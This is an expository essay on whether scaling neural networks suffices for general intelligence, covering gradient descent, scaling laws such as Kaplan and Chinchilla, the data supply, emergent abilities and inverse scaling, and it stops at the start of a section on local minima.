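# Why bigger neural networks may not be enough: local optima, heuristic solutions and the choice of architecture

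## The claim that scale is enough, and the steps it depends on

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging existing kinds of neural network, and training them on more data with more computation, is enough to reach general intelligence. Someone can accept that larger networks do better than smaller ones and still doubt that scale is enough without changes to the network's design, how it learns or what it learns from.

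### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function to the units of the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, which is how the units are connected and what operations they carry out.

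Training usually starts from random parameters. The network makes a prediction, a loss function turns the error into a single number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower that number. The standard algorithm is gradient descent. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter (the gradient) and moves every parameter a small step downhill:

new w = old w − (step size) × (gradient)

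Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and predicts y as w times x. The only training example is x = 2, y = 6, so the right value of w is 3. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the error is −4 and the squared loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.026. Training a real network adjusts billions of parameters at once in this way, usually with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

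For a language model, the examples are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a large corpus. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of one quarter gives 2 bits, and an even guess among 50,000 tokens gives almost 16. Researchers also measure the loss on text held back from training, to check that the model hasn't just memorized its training data.

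### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

An earlier version of the idea appears in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and self-play brought similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helped at first in each field but later held back progress.

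The lesson is broader than the scaling hypothesis. Sutton named two methods that keep improving with computation, search and learning. Search is different from enlarging a network, and the 1997 chess program relied on it with little learning. The lesson also doesn't specify which kind of learning to scale up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, paraphrased Sutton's objection to language models: a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments, so the industry may be scaling the wrong thing.

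GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and trained only on predicting the next token, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In response, the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that distinguishes a strong and a weak position on scaling. The strong position is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen's examples of such architectures are convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image, and self-attention, which lets a network draw on any earlier part of a text as it processes the current token. The weak position, which Branwen attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, is that people must still find the right algorithms,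 module by module, although each module will be very large and can itself scale.

Even the strong form therefore depends on somebody first finding the scalable architecture. Recent statements of the hypothesis add more conditions. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026), Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described a version from 2017 that lists seven factors and that he called basically the same as Sutton's idea. Raw computation, the quantity of data and the length of training are scale in the ordinary sense. The others are design choices: data of good quality and broad distribution, an objective that can go on scaling, and techniques that keep the numbers stable during training. Amodei also considered reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for achieving a goal, an example of the same hypothesis. If a model built on all seven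 factors succeeded, that would not settle whether size and data alone would have been enough.

### What "general intelligence" has to mean

To test the claim that scale will produce general intelligence, researchers need a way to tell when it has. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wrote that there is no clear framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that this contributes to subjective claims.

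The most concrete proposal comes from Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on psychological testing. These include mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. They adapted human tests to score machines on each ability, then averaged the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports averages of 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5, which was released in 2025.

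The average is a weak point because a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in storing new memories would score 90%, though it could not learn a job over a month as any adult can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a further problem with the tests themselves. A standardised human test gives reproducible results on a machine, but that does not show that it measures the same thing in the machine as in people.

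The term is still useful despite both problems, but here it should mean something narrower: adult human competence across the whole range of cognitive tasks, where strength on some tasks doesn't make up for weakness on others. The tasks used to test this should be chosen before the training run and include kinds absent from the training data. A model that did well only on familiar kinds of problem would leave the hypothesis undecided.

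### The argument from next-word prediction

Branwen argues that predicting text can lead a network to understanding because human writing depends on logic, causality and knowledge of people and things. Once a network has learned the easy regularities, it can lower its loss further only by learning the hard ones. In Branwen's account, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies lowers that to around 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and associations between words to just under 3. By about 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Later gains are smaller but more important. For example, a model that always matches "he" or "she" to the person named beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and attributes the gap between a model and that level to everything the model still fails to understand.

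In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse laid out the reasoning as premises, in order to collect the objections to it. (Skalse presented them as other people's best arguments and professed high uncertainty.) The standard version runs:

1. Next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a system which solved it could solve every other problem in AI. The usual ground is that human-level question answering would be enough for this, and that a question is a text waiting for its continuation.
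2. Performance at next-word prediction improves smoothly with parameters, training time and data, and the level it approaches is at least human.

Continued scaling would therefore reach human-level prediction, and with it AGI.

As it stands the argument fails, because language models passed the human level at next-token prediction long ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in random web text. People were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who each guessed more than 500 tokens did no better than the rest. Part of the gap may come from the odd way tokens split words, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. But in a second experiment, which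 estimated human loss indirectly from bets between pairs of tokens, people again did worse than small models.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.7 bits on which Branwen's comparison rests. Branwen later wrote in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even tiny models seem superhuman at prediction but fall far short of people on real tasks. The simple account is therefore missing something, perhaps that humans predict the important tokens better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests a more mundane explanation, that models may score well because they store more general knowledge than any person, and warns that a good predictor may still plan poorly.

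Skalse offered two repairs to the argument. The first replaces human-level prediction with a much higher level. It claims that the limit language models approach is so good that prompting a model at that limit would get human-level answers to anything. The second claims that a model near its limit would contain internal circuits for all or most of the tasks that intelligent behaviour involves, even if someone had to extract them.

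Skalse answered the first repair with a counterexample, a machine that stores its whole training set in a lookup table. If a context is in the table, the machine outputs the continuation that most often followed it. Otherwise, it guesses uniformly. With enough data and storage, this machine can also reach any level of performance, up to the limit set by the randomness inherent in language. It satisfies the premises as well as a language model does, so if they prove that language models will become AGI, they also prove that the lookup table will.

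The table would be far too large to fill from training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible contexts of just ten tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but if only one in a billion billion made sense, there would still be 10^29 entries to fill, and training sets contain trillions (10^12) of tokens. So it isn't enough to argue that a method would eventually reach the required level. The argument also needs the premise that language models get there with a practical amount of data and computation, and Skalse judged it unclear whether they do. The same premise explains a pattern that Skalse found across AI. For example, decision trees, which classify by a series of simple tests, can get 45% on a standard image recognition benchmark, but no one can get them to 99%. A large enough tree with enough images would manage it in principle, but the early success didn't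 show how much more data and computation that would take.

The second repair drew a good reply in the comments on Skalse's post. Text on the internet includes people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing evidence, so plausibly the simplest program that predicts such text does these things as well. Skalse answered that training almost certainly does not find the simplest program. It might find a huge collection of heuristics instead, a heuristic being a rule that gives right answers on some range of inputs without carrying out the general procedure. Such a collection could write convincingly and still lack the general algorithm, the procedure that is right on every input of the task, including kinds that training never showed. This seems to me​

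an that the second repair depends on which solutions training actually finds, and no premise about the level of the loss can settle that.

### What would refute the hypothesis

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) considered whether evidence could refute the claim, and divided it differently from Branwen. Their weak hypothesis is that the loss on held-back text falls as a power law in the computation spent on training, so that each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by the same fraction. Finding that the curve flattens would refute this. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They judged this unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what size. If a model lacks some ability, a defender can always reply that a larger one may have it.

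Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the weak claim uninteresting by itself, since people care about the loss only as a sign of ability. They also doubted the available measures of machine intelligence. Human intelligence tests correlate with one another, which gives psychologists reason to think they measure a common ability, but nobody has shown the same for machines. They did not conclude that machines lack intelligence, because a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

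Their objection is sound against a hypothesis that includes unpredictability as one of its claims, but the scaling hypothesis doesn't have to include it. A proponent could name the tasks, the architecture and the training budget in advance, and the result could then count against the hypothesis. The critics themselves recommend a similar approach, with exact predictions and publicly registered tests. This is also needed for Skalse's missing premise, because if the budget can always grow, no failure can count against the claim.

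### Three sources of error

A trained network can fall short of the best possible predictor for different reasons, and scale does not act on them equally. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separated the reasons by comparing four predictors:

- B, the best predictor that could exist for the task;
- F, the best one that the chosen family of functions contains (for a network, the best setting of its parameters);
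- T, the member of the family that fits the training data best;
- A, the one that the training algorithm actually delivers.

Write E for the average error on new data. The shortfall of the delivered predictor is then a sum of three gaps:

E(A) − E(B) = [E(F) − E(B)] + [E(T) − E(F)] + [E(A) − E(T)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which measures how closely the network can express the solution. The second is the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample represents the task imperfectly. The third is the optimisation error, the loss added by not finding the best fit. With invented losses of 1.0 bits for B, 1.1 for F, 1.3 for T and 1.6 for A, the three errors would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, a total shortfall of 0.6. Half of that shortfall would come from optimisation rather than from what the network can express or how much data it was trained on.

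Bottou and Bousquet tabulated how the size of the family of functions, the number of examples and the accuracy of the optimisation affect each error and the training time. A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error, tends to raise the estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower the estimation error but also lengthen training. For the optimisation error, they gave a direction only for the accuracy of the optimisation itself. Size and data therefore act directly only on the approximation and estimation errors. They may still affect the optimisation error indirectly, and Branwen argues in the essay that they do, claiming that larger networks learn faster and more stably. The formula neither supports nor excludes this empirical claim.

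Bottou and Bousquet analysed the third term, optimisation error, for losses shaped like a single bowl. Gradient descent on such a loss always heads for the one minimum, so the error comes from stopping early. A neural network's loss landscape, the surface formed by its loss over all settings of its parameters, is more complicated. It can have local minima, which no small change improves although a distant setting may be better. It can also have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead down, and plateaus, where the slope is so slight that the loss hardly falls. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen, whose earlier essay did much to spread the strong hypothesis, suggested that current training settles into the nearest local minimum, a mix of memorised data and statistical shortcuts that misses the true algorithm. Branwen rated the essay's overall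 proposal "unlikely", but it shows that someone can believe in scale and still worry about bad optima.

The formula also assumes that T is unique, but an overparameterised network, which has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly, usually has many settings that fit equally well. The one that training finds depends on the inductive bias, meaning anything in the architecture, training method or data format that favours some solutions over others. In addition, the formula measures error only on new data of the same kind as the training data, so a heuristic that works on all such data counts as a perfect solution even if it fails on unfamiliar cases.

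The hypothesis accordingly needs several things to be true at once, and different evidence bears on each:

| What scale alone requires | Where it enters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling with size and data | Approximation and estimation error | A loss curve that flattens early, or needs more text than exists |
| Lower loss brings general ability | Outside the formula | Models with lower loss that do no better on tasks named in advance |
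| Training finds good solutions | Optimisation error | A network that can hold a solution, which gradient descent keeps missing |
| The solutions are general algorithms | Inductive bias | High accuracy on familiar inputs and failure on new kinds |
| The architecture permits them | Approximation error | A proof that no setting of the parameters solves the task |

A failure in any row at one network size does not refute the hypothesis, because a larger network might succeed. To test the hypothesis, we need to know how the failure changes as networks grow, and whether it disappears within a budget someone could afford.

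## What scaling laws predict, and how loss relates to ability

The step in the scaling hypothesis with the best evidence is that loss falls as networks and their training data grow, because researchers can measure this directly. They train many small networks, record how well each predicts text held back from training, and fit a curve to the results to forecast the loss of larger networks. Such a curve is usually called a scaling law, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as only a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes.

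### The power laws of 2020

The first widely used laws for language models came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most were transformers, the self-attention architecture that GPT-3 also uses. The loss followed a simple formula in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding it back:

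L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). D is the number of training tokens, and C is the computation in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations). The loss L is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

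The first formula predicts that ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. Ten times the data lowers it by 20%, and ten times the computation by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found no deviation from these trends, some of which spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This supported the view that size matters more than design, though the comparison covered only variations on one architecture.

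The formulas can't hold for ever, because they predict that the loss will approach zero as N, D or C grows. No predictor can reach zero loss on human text, since nobody can be sure which name follows "My sister is called". Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves had to flatten eventually. Two of their formulas contradict each other at large scale, and from this they estimated that the laws would break down by roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, though they called these values highly uncertain.

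### The Chinchilla formula, term by term

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 transformers, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A and B are constants, unrelated to the letters in Bottou and Bousquet's split of the error, although the terms roughly correspond to that split. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly random. A/N^α is the approximation error, the loss added because the model has a finite size. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps, so it combines estimation error and optimisation error.

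This means the formula can't reveal bad optima by itself. If every network in the experiment had missed some regularity in the same way, whatever its size, the resulting loss would have become part of the fitted value of E. A different kind of network or training method might therefore reduce this "irreducible" loss.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For that model the terms come to:

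size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083

data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163

The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats, where 0.083 is the size term and 0.163 is the data term. A network ten times larger, trained on the same text, would have a size term of 0.038 and a loss of 1.89. An infinitely large one would still have a loss of 1.85, because the data term would not change. By these constants, making the network ten times larger gives more than half of the reduction in loss that is possible from increasing size alone with that amount of text.

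The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI, recovered about 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because its constants had been rounded. The exponent 0.28 stood for 0.2849, and the missing digits matter over a trillion tokens. The rest of the error arose because the optimisation program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

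| Predicted loss, in nats | Published constants | Epoch AI refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Size term at 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Total with ten times the parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Total with ten times the tokens | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| Total with ten times both | 1.814 | 1.886 |

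The refit barely changes the size term, but it halves the data term and raises the floor, which is the lowest loss any network can reach. As the last row shows, a hundredfold increase in computation would bring the loss to 1.814 with the published constants, just below the refit's floor. The floor is still uncertain, since *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) puts it between 1.76 and 1.79 using the same experiments.

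The form of the equation is also open to question. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), ordinary regression methods, including a small neural network, predicted the Chinchilla data better than the Chinchilla formula did. *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 laws' way of joining size and data with Chinchilla's exponents, and mostly gets lower prediction errors than the Chinchilla formula. The smooth decline in loss is among the best replicated findings in the field, and the equation summarizes past runs well. But any long extrapolation depends on the floor, and the uncertainty in the floor is about as large as the reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase in computation.

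### How a training recipe passed for a law of scale

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a fixed amount of compute allows either a larger network or more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute (C) should go into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the network would be more than five times larger, but the text would less than double. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, because data has a larger exponent than size in the formulas for loss. The advice came from another formula, for training that stops early. In that formula, the extra loss from taking too few steps shrinks very fast as steps are added (the exponent is 0.76), so additional size lowers loss more than additional steps do.

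The advice shaped the models of the next two years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer by three methods. In one, they chose nine amounts of compute and trained networks of many sizes with each, giving the smaller networks more text so that the compute stayed the same. For each amount, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller networks could not express what was in the data and larger ones had seen too little of it. The best size grew with compute, C, as C^0.49, which means that size and text should grow almost equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla with roughly as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.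 It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from school level to professional examinations.

Why had the 2020 study gone wrong? Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt its set-up, got an exponent of 0.86 for size on one dataset, and then corrected one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs. (Kaplan's own raw figure was 0.88, which his team had adjusted to 0.73.)

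- Kaplan's team had left out the cost of the final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This understated the cost of large networks by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- Training usually begins with a warmup, in which the step size rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same long warmup for every network, so small ones had to train for longer than was efficient just to get through it. A warmup in proportion to size brought the exponent to 0.60.
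- Tuning the batch size, step size and one further optimiser setting separately for each network brought it to 0.52, and to 0.50 on a second dataset.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a related cause. Kaplan's 2020 parameter count left out embeddings, which make up a large share of a small network but a negligible share of a large one. When Pearce and Song restricted Chinchilla's curve to Kaplan's model sizes and left out the embeddings, they recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Hoffmann's team had attributed the discrepancy to the schedule for shrinking the step size during training, but both later studies tested that explanation and found that it accounted for little.

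All these faults affected small networks more than large ones. An error that affects every size equally only shifts a line on a logarithmic plot, but one that shrinks as networks grow changes the line's slope, and extrapolation magnifies the change. The apparent effect of scale was partly a result of how one team trained its small models, and it led laboratories to build oversized networks for two years. Current curves call for the same caution. Porian and colleagues found that better tuning improved the loss a great deal in small runs and only marginally in their larger ones, so tuning alone can change how steep a scaling curve looks, as can a change of architecture.

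### The supply of text

Laboratories have since moved well past 20 tokens per parameter. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a history of the revisions, gives the example of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Chinchilla's ratio makes the best use of a single training run, but a company that will answer hundreds of millions of requests a day would rather spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

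Either way, the supply of text limits D. By Hoffmann's projections, a network with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute budget, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expects training to use it up between 2026 and 2032. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a network of 15 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but for only 160 billion parameters at Llama 3's ratio.

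*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this problem as an invented debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic extrapolates the curves to estimate that a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations to train, and would need 100,000 times as much data as is available. (With the later Epoch AI estimate, the factor is nearer 2,000.) The believer answers that such a shortage would only reflect how much people happen to have written, and that it would be astonishing if a simple program could become a human-level mind with a larger internet but not with the existing one.

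The believer's reply is fair in principle, but the hypothesis has to work within a budget someone could afford, and it requires more text than exists. The sceptic's forecast has also held up poorly, since AI systems came to write research papers with far less computation than 10^35 operations. But those systems also relied on reinforcement learning, curated data and longer reasoning, so their success doesn't show that more pretraining would have been enough.

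Repeating the same text helps up to a point. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the Chinchilla form to training with several passes over the data. It adds a term for overfitting, the loss caused by memorising the training sample. This term grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of distinct tokens. When text is plentiful, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. As text becomes more expensive, the best use of a budget shifts to smaller models that make more passes over a smaller corpus, so a shortage of data limits the useful model size as well as D.

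### What each gain costs

Even with unlimited text, small exponents mean that modest reductions in loss take large increases in computation, as the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Under the 2020 law, loss falls as the twentieth root of computation, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. Ord noted that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before, and that most fields would regard such a small return on added computation as a sign of failure. Better algorithms cut the computation needed by about a factor of three each year, but in Ord's account they change only the law's constant factor, not its exponent.

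The arithmetic is right, but it measures progress against a loss of zero, which no model can reach. Pearce and Song give the corresponding law for the excess over the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach, with an exponent of 0.178. Halving the excess then takes about 50 times more computation instead of a million. Four halvings in a row would still take about six million times more. The choice of baseline also affects the exponent that researchers report. In one case in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), adding a floor to the formula raised the fitted exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and made the fit almost perfect.

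People who believed in scaling already expected it to require large amounts of computation. Branwen's short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* points out that returns have always diminished under these laws, and that the reason to worry would be a loss worse than the curve predicts. The curves have predicted loss well. OpenAI used them to predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) adds that the laws measure computation as an abstract count of operations, so progress can continue despite poor returns if engineers keep making those operations more efficient. On this account, the industry has kept moving along the curve partly through efficiency and not through scale alone.

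Ord conceded that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures improve, and that a tiny reduction in loss may be extremely valuable. Whether it is depends on how much ability the reduction brings.

Chinchilla and Gopher show how a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. The published constants predict a loss for Chinchilla about 0.06 nats below Gopher's, and the refit predicts about 0.03 below, a difference of 1 to 3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and 65.1% on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, compared with 54.4%. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are routine, so a small change in it can hide a large change on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a slightly different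 data mix. Chinchilla is the smaller network, so in this case the gain in ability came from more text rather than more parameters.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Some scores stay flat while loss falls a long way, then rise steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the curve from small models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the largest, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better.

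A model's failure at one size can be mistaken for a limit of its architecture. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be to blame. Chinchilla also failed, but Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, scored above chance with the same general kind of architecture and the same objective.

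These results are old now, and the model size needed for a given ability can change. Wei and colleagues warned that better data might give smaller models the same abilities. Within a year, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a more basic objection in 2023, which *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises. They argued that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.98, the score for exact answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35% to 82%. The model improves at every step, but its score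 stays near zero at first and then leaps. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted continuous measures instead, most of the leaps became smooth curves.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose scores still looked random. They doubted that requiring every part of a long answer to be correct fully explained the jumps in scores, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

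If the metric explains the jumps, the hypothesis is easier to test. Where a smooth quantity underlies them, a proponent can extrapolate it and commit to a date or a budget, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection loses its force. However, someone who needs the sum of two numbers needs all of its digits, so the jump in exact answers is still what matters to them, whatever causes it.

### Abilities that follow the loss

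Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the link between loss and ability more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese corpus, and tracked their scores on 12 sets of questions as the loss fell. Models with equal loss got equal scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

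On eight of the sets, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two of examination questions and two of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, also stayed flat until that threshold and then rose, so the choice of metric can't explain every sudden improvement.

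This is the best evidence linking loss to ability, but the models all used the same corpus, tokenization and architecture, so the figure of 2.2 is not universal. Within those limits, larger size helped only by lowering the loss, which more text also did. This is evidence against the idea that large networks find qualitatively better solutions than small ones at the same loss, at least for these tasks and this kind of training.

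Later experiments suggest why some jumps are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained addition models repeatedly from different random starts and tested them on numbers of unfamiliar length. The results fell into two clusters, success and failure, with few runs in between. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the loss on the worst single digit. If larger networks are more likely to succeed, the average over many runs can rise smoothly with size, while a series with only one run at each size shows a jump. The experiments on phase transitions in small transformers also found abrupt changes, which appeared at the same time in several continuous measures of the models' output. Both sets of experiments used small models, so they show that real jumps can happen, but not how often they happen in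 frontier models.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a different doubt, that many of the supposed new abilities are combinations of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If so, the abilities are easier to explain but still as useful. Whether they are less general depends on how well models handle unfamiliar problems, which standard test scores don't show.

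### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Lower loss does not always bring more ability, and models can get worse at some tasks as they grow. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was an early example. Among the models tested in 2021, the largest were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

McKenzie and colleagues then ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find more cases, and described the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one task, the model must end a well-known saying with a different last word. A small model may do this by luck, while a larger one has memorised the saying and gives the usual ending. In another, the model must answer a question about a redefined mathematical symbol, and larger models were more likely to answer with the usual meaning.

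Many of these declines did not last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had used five times more training computation than any model in the contest. Performance on six tasks fell and then rose again, one task improved with size throughout, and only four still got worse. They suggested that a task with a U-shaped curve contains an easier task that acts as a distraction. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easier task, and the largest can ignore it and do the intended one. Performance on TruthfulQA also recovered. Chinchilla answered 43.6% of its questions correctly without examples, against 29.5% for Gopher, which Hoffmann and colleagues took as a sign that better modelling of the training text could be enough to improve results.

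A downward trend is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit, since it may be the first part of a U-shaped curve. An upward trend is also weak evidence that performance will keep improving, because nobody knew in advance which tasks would reverse. The reason four tasks did not recover matters more than their number. Where the training text strongly favours the wrong answer, a better predictor of text gives that answer with more confidence, and this lowers the loss.

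An ability can also lag behind the loss without getting worse. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner who calls much of it tacit knowledge, argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed kind of data. When models were weak, getting better at web text improved nearly everything. At larger scale that link weakens, because a model can keep lowering its loss by learning the styles of forums and celebrity gossip long before it learns much about rare subjects such as research mathematics. More scale should still help with those subjects, but extremely slowly.

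Much smaller models can learn the wanted skills if their training data is chosen to contain them. The essay gives this as a main reason why tiny models now outperform the giant models of a few years ago. Models tend to have a lower loss on mathematics and code than on ordinary web text, because the wording is more predictable. One model can therefore have a lower loss than another because its test text is easier. You can learn little about two models' abilities by comparing their losses unless both were predicting the same text.

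## Whether large networks get stuck in local minima

Larger networks reach a lower loss, but this doesn't mean that training finds the best weights for each network, because gradient descent could get stuck in a poor local minimum.

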